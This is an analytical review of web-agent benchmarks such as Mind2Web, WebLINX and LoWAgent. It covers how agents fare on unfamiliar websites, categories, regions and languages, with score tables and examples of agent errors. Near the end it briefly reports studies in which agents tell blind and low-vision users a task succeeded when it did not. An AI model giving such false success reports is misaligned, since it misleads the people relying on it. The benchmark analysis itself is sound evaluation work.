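The model does poorly on menus on new websites because it receives the options of every menu on the page in a single list that doesn't show which menu each option belongs to. On an unfamiliar page, it has to match options to menus and then copy the chosen option's text exactly. Gan and colleagues added a component that considers only the options of the menu already chosen. This raised the success rate on new websites from 14.8% to 39.8%, slightly above the 36.2% that the combined system reached on familiar ones. The menus on the new websites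 were therefore not harder in themselves, although there were only 72 menu steps.

Lù and colleagues recorded individual mistakes by the fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B and by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that also accepts screenshots as input. They did not sort these mistakes by split, so the examples show what can go wrong on an unfamiliar page but not how often.

In some of the mistakes, the agent acted on an element that was plausibly related to the task but had the wrong function. When an instructor wanted the week's top questions from a discussion site, LLaMA-2-13B clicked "Top Questions", which was only a heading, while GPT-4V correctly chose the "Week" button. On a sign-in page, GPT-4V typed the email address into the password field.

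On a translation site, the passage was already in the text box and the list of languages was open, so the only remaining step was to choose French. GPT-4V typed the passage again instead, and LLaMA-2-13B clicked when it should have entered the language.

Other mistakes concern the order of steps. On a food delivery site, the instructor asked to change the location to Las Vegas when the window for changing it was already open. GPT-4V tried to close the window and reopen it, which could have trapped it in a loop. On a restaurant booking page where the location was already filled in, GPT-4V retyped "Madrid, Spain" and GPT-4T tried to put a date in the location box. A smaller fine-tuned LLaMA model correctly submitted the form. An agent needs to recognise how far a task has progressed, and websites differ in how they show it.

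### Has the gap narrowed since 2023?

Published scores suggest that the gap on Mind2Web has narrowed for the stronger agents, although few recent papers report both splits. Gan and colleagues list their results alongside those of SeeAct, the GPT-4V agent that Zheng and colleagues introduced with Multimodal-Mind2Web, and of Aguvis, a 2024 agent that uses only screenshots, among other earlier results.

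| Agent | Cross-Task | Cross-Website | Gap in points | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct with Flan-T5-XL, 2023 | 52.0% | 38.9% | 13.1 | 75% |
| SeeAct with GPT-4V, 2024 | 40.2% | 32.4% | 7.8 | 81% |
| Aguvis 7B, 2024 | 60.4% | 54.6% | 5.8 | 90% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B, 2026 | 49.3% | 45.0% | 4.3 | 91% |

Aguvis is the strongest evidence of progress, because it beat MindAct on familiar websites and its score dropped less than half as much on new ones. SeeAct also had a smaller drop, but this is weaker evidence because its score was lower.

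However, the agents did not all face the same test. MindAct's figures come from the original Mind2Web, where it could choose the correct element only if its ranker had kept it. For Qwen3-VL, Gan and colleagues included the correct element among at most 64 candidates whenever it could be shown, and counted the step as a failure when it could not. This happened more often on Cross-Task (86 of 1,339 steps) than on Cross-Website (46 of 1,019), so counting these failures narrows the gap. Without them, Qwen3-VL scored 50.4% on Cross-Task and 44.5% on Cross-Website, a gap of 5.9 points.

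A "new" website is also less certain to be new to the model than it once was. Qwen3-VL trained on about 213,000 steps, of which only 7,300 came from Mind2Web. The rest came from other collections, including 38,000 from WebLINX. A website absent from Mind2Web's training split can still appear in one of these collections or in the model's pretraining data. The gap may therefore have narrowed partly because the training data covers more of the web, possibly including the test websites, and partly because models handle unknown pages better.

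An experiment with an older model is consistent with this explanation. *Turbocharging Web Automation* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) kept MindAct's design and the small Flan-T5-base model but added a compressed record of the pages the agent had already visited. Step success rose from 39.35% to 43.47% on Cross-Task and from 28.54% to 31.83% on Cross-Website. The gap grew slightly, from 10.8 to 11.6 points, and Cross-Website success stayed at about 73% of Cross-Task success. The record helped the agent on both kinds of website but did not make it less dependent on familiarity.

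Some recent agents keep the language model fixed and store their experience outside it. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) describes one that saves procedures as a mix of code and written instructions. The agent reached 38.1% on Cross-Website and 39.7% on Cross-Domain, almost the same as MindAct in 2023.

With agents of this kind, the tasks in a split may not be new, whatever the split is called. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment where the agent built its memory from tasks in each Mind2Web test split and then revisited tasks in the same split for evaluation. The paper warns that "Cross-Website" is then only the name of a subset. A high score on it can show that the agent learned well from experience on those websites, but it can't be compared with MindAct's 38.9%.

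## Is a new category of website harder than a new website?

A new category probably lowers a fine-tuned agent's score by a few points more than a new website does, but neither Mind2Web nor WebLINX isolates the effect. On Mind2Web, MindAct with Flan-T5-XL got 38.9% of steps right on new websites in familiar domains (Cross-Website) and 39.6% in new domains (Cross-Domain). Deng and colleagues concluded that the difficulty comes mainly from the variety of website designs, not from the subject matter. On WebLINX, the fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B scored 27.0 on new websites (TEST-WEB) but only 24.3 on new subcategories (TEST-CAT), which Lù and colleagues thought was probably the hardest of their splits. The two suites disagree less than these scores suggest.

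A website in a new category is always a new website too. To measure how much the new category alone lowers an agent's score, researchers have to subtract the drop on new websites in familiar categories, and that only works if the two sets of websites are otherwise equally hard.

### The near tie on Mind2Web

Flan-T5-XL's averages over five runs were even closer, at 39.5% and 39.6%, so the tie does not depend on a single run. The two smaller versions of Flan-T5 did slightly better in new domains, by 1.0 and 1.3 points.

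Deng and colleagues explain this by pointing out that tasks in different domains share many operations. Finding a dentist and finding a restaurant both involve searching for a place and choosing from a list. If an agent's main problem is navigating unfamiliar pages, it will have that problem on any new site, whatever the subject.

However, the Cross-Domain tasks may be easier than the Cross-Website tasks. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 scored 16.2% on Cross-Website and 18.6% on Cross-Domain, and Flan-T5-XL scored 7.8% and 11.7%. GPT-4 scored lower on Cross-Domain (26.4%) than on Cross-Website (30.1%), but it was tested on only 50 tasks per split.

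Newer models show the same pattern more clearly. *BrowserForge* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on Multimodal-Mind2Web, and all 18 did worst on Cross-Website. GPT-5, for example, got 45.0% of steps right on Cross-Website, 48.2% on Cross-Domain and 47.7% on Cross-Task. Twelve of the models, including GPT-5, were general-purpose models used without further training, and they averaged 4.9 points higher on Cross-Domain than on Cross-Website.

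MindAct scored only 0.7 points higher on Cross-Domain than on Cross-Website. If Cross-Domain is about five points easier, an agent unaffected by the change of domain should have scored nearly 44% there, so the similar scores could hide a loss of about four points. This estimate is rough because the newer models worked from screenshots, used the cleaned version of the data, and may have been trained on some of the websites. Cross-Website also has only ten websites, so two or three unusually hard ones could lower every model's score.

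### Which WebLINX split is hardest?

Lù and colleagues based their remark about TEST-CAT on LLaMA-2-13B, but their appendix gives scores for 14 fine-tuned models. The hardest split differs from model to model. These are the overall scores of six of them:

| Fine-tuned model | TEST-WEB | TEST-CAT | TEST-GEO | TEST-VIS | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | 27.0 | 24.3 | 25.9 | 25.0 | TEST-CAT |
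| GPT-3.5 | 23.2 | 20.2 | 21.9 | 20.5 | TEST-CAT |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 25.8 | 24.6 | 24.4 | 24.7 | TEST-GEO |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B | 26.8 | 25.1 | 24.6 | 24.1 | TEST-VIS |
| Flan-T5-3B | 25.1 | 23.7 | 23.5 | 22.9 | TEST-VIS |
| Fuyu-8B | 22.0 | 20.4 | 19.5 | 18.6 | TEST-VIS |

Of the 14 models, seven score lowest on TEST-VIS, six on TEST-CAT and one on TEST-GEO. Some margins are tiny. LLaMA-2-7B's scores on these three splits are within 0.4 points of each other.

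The answer also depends on the metric. Ten of the 14 models score lowest on TEST-GEO when choosing elements, while 13 score lowest on TEST-VIS when producing messages, typed text and web addresses. The overall score combines both skills, so a model's weakest split depends partly on whether it is worse at finding elements or at producing text.

The narrower claim that new subcategories are harder than new websites has much better support, since all 14 models scored lower on TEST-CAT than on TEST-WEB. The median difference is small, at 1.3 points. LLaMA-2-13B, the model in the main text, overstates the typical difference because its gap of 2.7 points is about twice the median and second only to GPT-3.5's 3.0. The 14 results are also not independent, because every model was tested on the same turns and most received their candidate elements from the same ranker.

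### What TEST-CAT contains

TEST-CAT shares some subcategories with TRAIN, including the two most common in WebLINX, probably because some demonstrations used several websites and combined these subcategories with rare ones. The counts support this explanation. The 13 subcategories absent from TRAIN appear 223 times in TEST-CAT, which has 223 demonstrations, so each demonstration probably contains one new subcategory. The shared subcategories appear another 93 times (61 for transport, 31 for chatbots and one for encyclopedias). Up to 42% of the demonstrations may therefore take place partly on a familiar kind of site, as when someone looks up train times and enters them in a spreadsheet. If agents do better on the familiar part, TEST-CAT scores understate how much harder a new subcategory is.

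TEST-CAT contains no medical sites, although Lù and colleagues illustrate it with the move from restaurant to medical bookings. Medical sites appear in TEST-GEO and in nine TEST-VIS demonstrations. The only booking sites in TEST-CAT are transport sites, which are common in TRAIN. Agents may well fail in the way the example describes, but the score of 24.3 is not evidence that they do.

Some sites in the split are much more like those in TRAIN than others. Etsy, a marketplace for handmade goods, counts as a new subcategory, though buying something there is much like buying from the online shops in TRAIN. The question-and-answer site Quora resembles the forums in TRAIN. But an agent is less likely to have practised the procedures for making slides, filling in a spreadsheet or using a translation tool.

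WebLINX as a whole also has only 19 websites in the 13 new subcategories, and nine of these subcategories have just one site. Google Slides is the only presentation tool, LinkedIn the only professional network and World Atlas the only geography site. Without a second presentation tool, we can't tell whether an agent does badly at making slides because it has never made them before or because Google Slides is an awkward website.

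Like TEST-CAT, both TEST-GEO and TEST-VIS contain subcategories absent from TRAIN. In TEST-VIS, these include spreadsheets, translation tools and book sites, and they appear up to 95 times in the 444 demonstrations. A ranking of the WebLINX splits therefore doesn't cleanly separate the difficulty of a new category from that of a new region or an instructor who cannot see the screen.

### Why the two suites disagree

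Mind2Web's Cross-Domain split is a broader change than TEST-CAT, yet Mind2Web shows the smaller penalty, so distance from the training data alone can't explain the difference.

Shared operations offer a better explanation. Many sites in Mind2Web's new domains may still work by searching, filtering and filling in forms, whereas a spreadsheet or slide editor does not. The procedure can therefore change a lot even when the subject changes little, and vice versa. If so, scores should fall slightly on Etsy and sharply on Google Slides, but Lù and colleagues do not report scores by subcategory. The choice of rare subcategories might also matter, if unusual kinds of site tend to need unusual actions. The published scores cannot separate these two explanations, because the same sites are both rare and different in how they work.

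The disagreement is not mainly due to how the metrics treat text, because it remains when the comparison covers only the choice of element. MindAct's element accuracy was nearly the same on Cross-Website (42.0%) and Cross-Domain (42.1%), while LLaMA-2-13B's element score fell from 24.2 on TEST-WEB to 20.7 on TEST-CAT. The scoring rules for elements also differ, so this comparison only partly rules out the metrics as the cause.

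The ranker is a more likely explanation. In Mind2Web, its 50 candidates included the right element at 85.3% of steps on new websites and 85.7% on new categories. In WebLINX, where the ranker keeps only ten candidates, they included the right element at 52.8% of turns on TEST-WEB and 44.1% on TEST-CAT. TEST-CAT was also the worst split for each of the other three rankers that Lù and colleagues tried. On TEST-CAT, the ranker's recall fell to 84% of its TEST-WEB level and LLaMA-2-13B's element score fell to 85%, so the ranker leaving out the right element more often could account for almost the whole loss.

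Pix2Act, which works from screenshots and receives no list of candidates, offers a partial check on whether the ranker caused the drop. The element score of its larger version fell only from 9.4 to 8.9, and that of its smaller version rose slightly. These scores are very low, though, and a three-billion-parameter version of MindAct fine-tuned on WebLINX also chose elements slightly better on TEST-CAT, even though it received the same ten candidates as LLaMA-2-13B. If the ranker did cause the drop, it may have done worse because it was trained without these subcategories, or because their pages are harder to search.

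Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning makes the two suites easier to compare. If training on familiar categories helps less in a new category, the gain from fine-tuning should be smaller there, whatever the starting score.

| Suite and model | Gain on new websites | Gain in new categories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, Flan-T5-XL | 31.1 | 27.9 | 3.2 |
| WebLINX, LLaMA-2-7B | 21.4 | 20.0 | 1.4 |
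| WebLINX, LLaMA-2-13B | 21.8 | 17.8 | 4.0 |
| WebLINX, GPT-3.5 | 14.8 | 12.0 | 2.8 |

(The gains are in points of step success for Mind2Web and of overall score for WebLINX. New categories are Cross-Domain and TEST-CAT.)

In all four cases, fine-tuning helped less in new categories, and the difference on Mind2Web is in the same range as those on WebLINX. This is the best evidence that a new category adds difficulty beyond that of a new website. It is also consistent with the newer models' scores on Mind2Web, which suggest a penalty of about four points.

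Other comparisons support this view less. GPT-4T, without fine-tuning, scored 11.8 on TEST-WEB and 9.5 on TEST-CAT, a loss of 19%, while the fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B lost 10%. In percentage terms, the difficulty of TEST-CAT could explain the fine-tuned model's whole drop. The starting scores in the table are also unreliable. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-2-13B did better on TEST-CAT than on TEST-WEB, at least partly because it chose the right type of action more often (47.5% of turns against 42.1%). That enlarges the difference of 4.0 points but is not evidence about the model's knowledge of the sites.

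### Recent results by domain

Several test suites from 2026 report agents' results by category of website, but most have no training split. Without one, a suite can show that some categories are harder than others, but it can't show that an agent does worse on categories it wasn't trained on.

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed breakdown in *WebForge*. They had AI agents build self-contained websites with pop-ups, cookie notices and delays, and kept 934 tasks that a checking agent could solve. They planned equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks in each of seven domains, which makes the domains more comparable than those in Mind2Web, although the checks removed about a quarter of the tasks. They then tested 14 model configurations, ten with screenshots and the DOM and four with the DOM only.

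| Domain | Average of all 14 | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5-Mini | Gemini-3-Pro, DOM only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer transactions | 48.3% | 72.2% | 51.3% | 61.7% |
| Content moderation | 48.3% | 67.2% | 56.8% | 56.0% |
| Enterprise processes | 51.1% | 82.4% | 50.4% | 61.1% |
| Use of tools | 51.6% | 76.6% | 58.2% | 56.7% |
| Platform management | 53.1% | 71.0% | 60.3% | 59.5% |
| Information retrieval | 56.9% | 79.4% | 73.8% | 57.5% |
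| Content creation | 57.2% | 80.9% | 67.9% | 62.6% |

Yuan and colleagues attribute the low scores on consumer transactions to long sequences of steps, such as filling a basket, entering an address and paying, in which one early mistake can ruin the rest. Content moderation requires judging borderline posts against a policy, and they think models have had little practice at this. Looking up facts and writing text are closer to what language models learn in pretraining.

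These explanations fit the averages better than they fit individual models. Enterprise processes were Gemini-3-Pro's best domain and GPT-5-Mini's worst. The ranking of domains also changes with whether the agent gets screenshots. The ten configurations with screenshots averaged 60.0% on information retrieval and 45.5% on consumer transactions, while the four without them averaged 48.9% and 55.4%. The two groups contain different models, but Gemini-3-Pro on its own shows the same reversal. A domain's difficulty therefore depends partly on the agent, whose view of the page can matter as much as the subject.

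Weaker agents' success rates seem to vary more across kinds of website. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) reports success rates on ten sites, each of a different kind. An agent built on Claude ranged from 77.8% on the question-and-answer site to 93.3% on the chat site. Qwen3.5-122B ranged from 25.6% on housing to 73.9% on food, and UI-TARS, a model specialised in operating screens, ranged from 8.9% to 71.1%. These figures have the same weakness as TEST-CAT. There is only one site of each kind, so the housing site may be hard for reasons unrelated to housing.

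*GTA* (2026) also reports sharp differences between domains, but the structure of the task matters too. In its tests, agents succeed much less often at healthcare and finance tasks that combine information from several websites than at tasks on a single site.

In WebForge, the average score varied by nearly nine points depending on the domain alone, even though no domain was held out of any training set. The gaps between new websites and new categories in Mind2Web (0.7 points) and WebLINX (2.7 points) are much smaller, so the choice of sites could account for both.

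More recent training sets rarely hold out a whole category of website. Bai and colleagues sorted their tasks into six domains and 24 subdomains, but they used these labels to check that training covered a broad range of topics, and excluded only the test websites. Tang and colleagues collected recordings from 203,238 websites across the open web and removed addresses that overlap with the benchmarks. For an agent trained on that much of the web, it is still easy to find new websites to test on, but much harder to find a new category.

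## What does a website from another region test?

A website from another region may differ in its language, formats and local rules. WebLINX's TEST-GEO split varies only some of these. Most of its websites are in English, and up to a third of its demonstrations involve kinds of website the agent never trained on. The fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B scored 25.9 on TEST-GEO, compared with 27.0 on new websites in general (TEST-WEB), and region may explain none of that small difference. Newer tests that present the same website in several languages show larger losses, especially for small models.

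### What changes between regions

If Lucia's were in Lyon instead of New York, booking a table there could differ in at least six ways.

| What changes | At Lucia's in Lyon | Does TEST-GEO vary it? |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The button reads "Réserver" | Rarely, if at all |
| Formats | The day comes before the month, and phone numbers look different | Yes |
| Currency | Menu prices are in euros | Yes |
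| Local services | Diners book through a French platform | Yes |
| Legal notices | A request for consent to cookies covers the page | Perhaps, on European sites |
| Identity checks | The site sends a code to a French mobile number | Hardly |

Identity checks are rare in the data because Lù and colleagues gave the annotators a shared account for sites that require a login, and told them to stop before doing anything with real consequences, such as booking a table or buying a ticket. Users often don't have to enter a local phone number or payment method until that last stage.

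### Which websites are in TEST-GEO?

The published list of WebLINX websites gives each site's region and address but not which split it belongs to. We can infer the likely members of TEST-GEO from the number of demonstrations in each subcategory. Twenty-three websites have a regional label other than "International", "USA" or "North America", and all of them belong to subcategories that occur in TEST-GEO. Together they cover every subcategory in the split except chatbots and calendars, which people probably used as extra tools during a task.

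Five of the 23 websites are Canadian, four are European, three are Australian and three are Indian. The other eight are one each for Scotland, the UK, Ireland, France, New Zealand, Singapore, the Philippines and South-East Asia as a whole.

At least 16 of the 23 sites in TEST-GEO are in English. Seven of them, including a guide to vets in Germany, have addresses that select the English version. Another nine, such as the New Zealand government's website and the NHS dentist finder, serve places where English is a main language. The addresses of the remaining seven sites, including those of the French railway SNCF and the European Commission, don't indicate the language, but these sites also offered English pages. TEST-GEO therefore mainly tests agents on the English-language web outside the United States.

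The kind of website changes along with the region.

| Subcategory | Demonstrations in TRAIN (of 969) | Demonstrations in TEST-GEO (of 290) |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 18 | 57 |
| Transport | 314 | 36 |
| Grocery | 0 | 30 |
| Government | 0 | 27 |
| Medical | 0 | 25 |
| Social events | 0 | 14 |

The four subcategories absent from TRAIN account for up to 96 demonstrations, or 33% of the split. Clothing shops appear in 20% of the split's demonstrations, compared with 2% of those in TRAIN.

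The rest of WebLINX can't separate the effect of a new region from that of a new category, because all its medical, government and grocery sites come from outside the United States. If an agent fails on the NHS dentist finder, the cause could be the British postcode, the unfamiliar task of finding a dentist or the layout of that page. It would be better to compare two regional versions of one service. WebLINX lists both Eventbrite and Eventbrite Australia, but all 14 demonstrations on event sites are in TEST-GEO, so agents train on neither.

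### How agents did on TEST-GEO

Of the 14 fine-tuned models that Lù and colleagues tested, ten scored lower on TEST-GEO than on TEST-WEB, by at most 2.4 points. The other four, the two smaller versions each of MindAct and Flan-T5, scored higher.

These similar totals combine two opposite differences. Most models were worse at choosing elements on TEST-GEO, where LLaMA-2-13B's element score was 22.0, compared with 24.2 on TEST-WEB. But all 14 models matched the navigator's chat messages better on TEST-GEO than on any other out-of-distribution split. LLaMA-2-13B averaged 41.9 on these chat turns, compared with 38.0 on TEST-WEB. An agent could therefore struggle with foreign pages and still get a similar overall score if it replies to the instructor in the expected words.

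Models without fine-tuning again help to show whether the split is simply harder. GPT-4T fell from 11.8 on TEST-WEB to 10.6 on TEST-GEO, about the same number of points as LLaMA-2-13B, although it had not trained on any region's websites in the suite. Fine-tuning also helped nearly as much in new regions as on new websites in general:

| Model | Gain from fine-tuning, TEST-WEB | Gain from fine-tuning, TEST-GEO |
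|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 21.4 | 20.8 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 21.8 | 21.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 14.8 | 13.1 |

The largest shortfall was 1.7 points. On new subcategories (TEST-CAT), the same three models fell short by 1.4 to 4.0 points. These results suggest that a website from a new region is little harder than any other new website, at least when the pages are in English.

### Why agents chose the wrong type of action

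Thirteen of the 14 fine-tuned models also had their lowest intent match on TEST-GEO among the four out-of-distribution splits. Intent match is the share of turns at which the agent picks the right type of action. LLaMA-2-13B, for example, reached 78.6% on TEST-GEO and 81.0% to 85.3% on the other three splits.

An agent that chooses the wrong type of action scores zero for that turn, whether the error is serious or just a harmless extra step. Suppose a navigator is looking for a dentist and the next recorded action is to type a postcode. An agent would score zero for clicking "Search" on the empty form or for sending the message "Here are the dentists near you." It would also score zero for clicking the postcode field, even though a person might reasonably click there before typing.

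It would be easy to conclude that agents lose track of what to do on foreign websites. The figures for each type of action point to a simpler explanation. These are LLaMA-2-13B's intent matches:

| Correct type of action | TEST-WEB | TEST-CAT | TEST-GEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 90.0% | 85.0% | 86.5% |
| Send a message | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Type text | 61.9% | 61.3% | 61.1% |
| Load an address | 58.2% | 47.7% | 50.0% |
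| Submit a form | 52.6% | 57.6% | 58.0% |
| Overall | 82.7% | 81.0% | 78.6% |

The agent did at least as well on TEST-GEO as on TEST-CAT for every type of turn except typing, where it scored 0.2 points lower. Its overall score was still 2.4 points lower on TEST-GEO, which can only happen if a larger share of the turns there are of types on which the agent scores poorly.

The smallest Flan-T5 model's results give a good estimate of this mix. The model predicted almost nothing except clicks and messages, so its intent match is roughly the share of turns where one of those was correct. That share was 83% on TEST-VIS, 81% on TEST-CAT, 78% on TEST-WEB and 77% on TEST-GEO, so TEST-GEO has the largest share of turns that require another action, such as typing.

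The extra typing may come more from the choice of websites than from geography. TEST-GEO has 28 demonstrations on finance sites, and the regional ones are a Canadian budget planner and a Canadian tax calculator. Both require users to type a lot of numbers, as they would in any country. A regional effect is slightly more plausible in the comparison with TEST-WEB, because LLaMA-2-13B recognised fewer of the turns that needed a click. But those clicks may also have been on unfamiliar kinds of website.

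### Which regions do agents train on?

Mind2Web cannot test a change of region, because it selects websites by their popularity in the United States. A site in its Cross-Website or Cross-Domain split is new to the agent but comes from the same national market as the training sites. A high score on either split is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would handle an Indian railway site or a Portuguese tax office's site.

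WebLINX covers more countries, but some of the sites it labels "International" are local versions. Hotels.com, Kayak and Momondo have this label, although their recorded addresses are those of the Indian sites. At least Kayak's Indian site was in the training data, because a sample action that Lù and colleagues took from TRAIN opens its flight search. Trivago's Indian site has the label "India" and probably belongs to TEST-GEO. An agent may already have practised with Indian prices and dates before it is tested there, so the region would not be new to it.

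### The same website in several languages

A cleaner test keeps the website and task the same and changes only the language. *LoWAgent* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) provides a working shop, forum, used-car market, railway site, airline site and government portal, each in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic. Each site runs on the same code and equivalent data in every language. There are 600 tasks in each of the five languages, which gives 3,000 versions. Of the 600 tasks, 150 require the agent to recognise something in an image.

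An AI model helped with the translation, and native speakers checked the results. The researchers also adapted the script and, on most sites, the numerals and currency. They left dates in one standard format, so the test does not cover confusion between day and month. The agent reads the page as text, and it fills in and submits a whole form in one action. A task counts as a success only if the final answer or the state of the website is correct.

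These are the task success rates on the 450 text tasks for six of the models:

| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Amharic | Amharic as a share of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | 84.9% | 82.7% | 82.4% | 79.1% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | 78.7% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 68.7% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | 74.7% | 72.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% | 82% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2% | 53.8% | 49.8% | 49.1% | 30.9% | 48% |
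| Gemma 3 27B | 52.9% | 40.7% | 43.1% | 41.8% | 34.2% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | 29.3% | 24.9% | 28.2% | 6.4% | 16% |

Because the tasks are the same, harder websites cannot explain these gaps. Language affected every model in the table, but Gemini lost only 1.5 points in Hindi, while Llama lost more than four-fifths of its English score in Amharic. GPT-6 Luna lost more than GPT-5.6 Luna in three of the four languages, so newer models were not always more robust. Monjur and colleagues ran all the models at their lowest reasoning settings, so the models might lose less with more reasoning.

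The loss also depends heavily on the website. GPT-6 Luna succeeded on 86.7% of the forum tasks in both English and Urdu, but its success on shop tasks fell from 90.7% in English to 44.0% in Urdu. Poor translation is unlikely to be the main reason, because Gemini completed 92.0% of the same shop tasks in Urdu. The change of currency cannot explain the whole pattern either, because the airline site kept US dollars and Western numerals in every language, and GPT-6 Luna's success rate there still fell from 89.3% to 61.3%.

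In one recorded failure, an agent shopping in Bengali found the right kind of product but skipped the price filter and chose an item at the wrong price. In English, it had searched for a product, applied the filter and chosen an item within the limit. The agent could evidently read enough Bengali to search the shop, but it still missed the filtering step.

Monjur and colleagues also made the agent close a cookie notice and decline an advertisement for an app before it could continue. Gemini's success rate in English fell from 86.4% to 11.3%, a far greater loss than any change of language had caused. GPT-6 Luna fell to 64.2% in English and 64.7% in Amharic, which removed the gap between the two languages. An agent can therefore handle a foreign language well and still get stuck before it reaches the page. The notice and the advertisement always appeared together, so the experiment cannot separate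 their effects.

Training can reduce the language gap. After training on 15 tasks from each website in all five languages, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B did better on the remaining tasks in every language, and they improved more in the other four languages than in English. The agents were tested on the same six websites they had trained on, so this experiment does not show whether the improvement would carry over to a new Bengali or Amharic site.

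*X-WebAgentBench* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) covers more languages but only one kind of website. It uses an English test shop machine-translated into 14 languages, with the 200 instructions per language that remained after checks by GPT-4 and by people. GPT-4o's task score averaged 37.1 out of 100, ranging from 18.5 in Thai to 43.2 in Turkish. It scored higher in Swahili (42.1) than in German (34.6), so the amount of text available in a language is a poor guide to these scores.

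The drop from English is less certain here than in the test with six websites. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o did more than 20% worse in other languages, but they took the English scores from an earlier study of the original shop. They tested the other languages on a simplified shop with a subset of the original instructions, so the English test was different.

The attempted remedies are more informative because they were tested on the same tasks. Translating everything into English with Google Translate raised the average score of Qwen2-7B, a small model, from 15.1 to 18.8, but lowered GPT-4o's from 37.1 to 29.0. In Arabic, GPT-4o's score fell from 41.3 to 2.2. Machine translation can help a model that reads the local language badly, but it can also make a stronger model fail tasks it would otherwise have completed.

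### Real foreign websites and local tasks

Translating an American shopping site leaves its products and the way it works unchanged. Real foreign websites avoid that problem, but they differ from American ones in several ways at once. *GTA* includes questions on real websites in German, Italian and Japanese. Browser Use, a widely used agent run here on GPT-4o, answered none of the German or Italian questions and 2.9% of the Japanese ones. It answered 8.2% of the questions on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention website and 6.0% of those on the National Institutes of Health website.

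The websites and questions differ as well as the language, so the paper goes too far in treating this result as evidence of a strong bias towards English. The scores in English are also so low that they could not drop much further. The tasks only involve finding information spread over several pages, so they do not test whether an agent could fill in a German form.

For *WorldBench*, Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote tasks separately for each setting to address the lack of local content. The 1,600 tasks cover seven languages and eight cultures, with the United States and Britain counted separately. Each task belongs to an invented person with a job and a location, and the documents use local names, dates and currencies. All nine models did best in English and worst in Chinese, and the strongest completed 49.2% of tasks without changing any unrelated file.

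These agents work with spreadsheets, emails and calendars, not websites, so the scores do not carry over directly to web agents. The Chinese tasks were written locally, which makes them more realistic than translations, but they may also be harder than the English tasks. Web tests share this problem. Ranaldi and colleagues used the same kinds of check in every setting, which makes the comparison fairer but does not ensure that the tasks are equally hard.

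### Finding local facts is a different skill

Many country-specific tests for "browsing agents" measure whether an agent can find an obscure fact. An agent answering a question about Korean poetry, for example, has to find and combine sources but may never press a button on a Korean page. Booking a table in Seoul would require it to operate a Korean website by choosing a date and filling in a form.

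*K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests the ability to find facts. Its core is 300 questions that annotators wrote by hand and native Korean speakers validated. One starts from a question in a 2018 mock university entrance exam. The agent has to identify the poet whose work the exam question discusses, find the poet's tenth published collection, and name its thirteenth poem. The agent may use a search tool up to ten times.

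GPT-5.5 answered 45.7% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 30.0%. Their reported scores on BrowseComp, the English benchmark that inspired this one, are 84.4% and 83.4%. The difference does not measure the effect of Korean alone, because the questions are different and the published BrowseComp scores may come from agents with more searches. Knowledge of Korean was not enough for success, since no model from South Korea's national AI programme scored above 10.3%.

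Lee and colleagues traced some failures to agents giving up early or producing malformed output. Other agents found relevant Korean pages but then misread a table, chose the wrong candidate or lost track of one of the conditions. All of these errors could also happen in English, and none involves entering a Korean address or passing an identity check.

Two other multilingual tests, *MARCA* (2026) and *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), also concern finding information. *MARCA* has 52 questions, each in English and Portuguese, which makes the two languages easier to compare. *HyperBrowseComp* has questions written independently in each language so that they reflect local phrasing and sources. *MAPS* (2025) translates existing tests for general agents into other languages, but these include repairing software and solving mathematics problems, so an average over them is weak evidence of how well an agent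 operates a website.

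## What changes when the person giving instructions cannot see the screen?

An instructor who cannot see the screen depends on the agent's messages to know what is on the page. In WebLINX's TEST-VIS split, the fine-tuned text-only agents chose elements better than on any other out-of-distribution split, but nearly all had their lowest text scores there. This suggests that the problem is more with what agents say than with where they click, although good replies also lose points for being worded differently. Studies with blind and low-vision people give more direct evidence that agents often leave out choices, or report success when the task is not finished.

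In TEST-VIS, the instructor cannot see the screen, but the navigator still has access to the whole page. Whether an agent needs screenshots is a separate question. LLaMA-2-13B reads only text on every split, so on TEST-VIS neither the instructor nor the agent sees an image of the page.

### Two conversations about the same flight

Suppose two people want to fly to Tokyo on 3 May. The first can see the navigator's browser and, when the results appear, asks for the Japan Airlines filter and then for the second flight on the list. The navigator clicks twice and only has to say "Alright" each time.

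The second person cannot see the results, so they have to ask which filters exist and which airlines are listed. Before they can choose, the navigator has to read the page and reply, for instance, that Japan Airlines flies direct for $940 and another airline has one stop for $710. The buttons are the same in both conversations, but the second conversation fails if the reply leaves out the cheaper flight.

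People who can see the page rely on it heavily when they give instructions. For *RealWebAssist*, Ye, Shi and colleagues recorded ten people telling an experimenter what to do on real websites. Their 1,885 instructions include requests such as "select the one to the right", which make sense only to someone looking at the same page. An agent trained on such instructions gets practice working out what a person is referring to, but little in describing a page to someone who can't see it.

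Lù and colleagues mention helping visually impaired users as one purpose of conversational agents, but they do not say that any of their eight annotators were blind. TEST-VIS therefore probably records sighted people who could not see the browser. An experienced screen-reader user might ask different questions, or have the page open in a screen reader while giving instructions.

### Better clicks, worse messages

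TEST-VIS demonstrations average 36 turns, compared with 40 to 48 in the other splits. Lù and colleagues attribute the difference to a lack of follow-up requests about things on the screen. The published percentages fit that explanation because they imply that navigators sent about six messages per demonstration in all four out-of-distribution splits but took fewer actions on the page in TEST-VIS. Messages therefore make up a larger share of turns there, about 34% compared with 29% or 30% in the other three.

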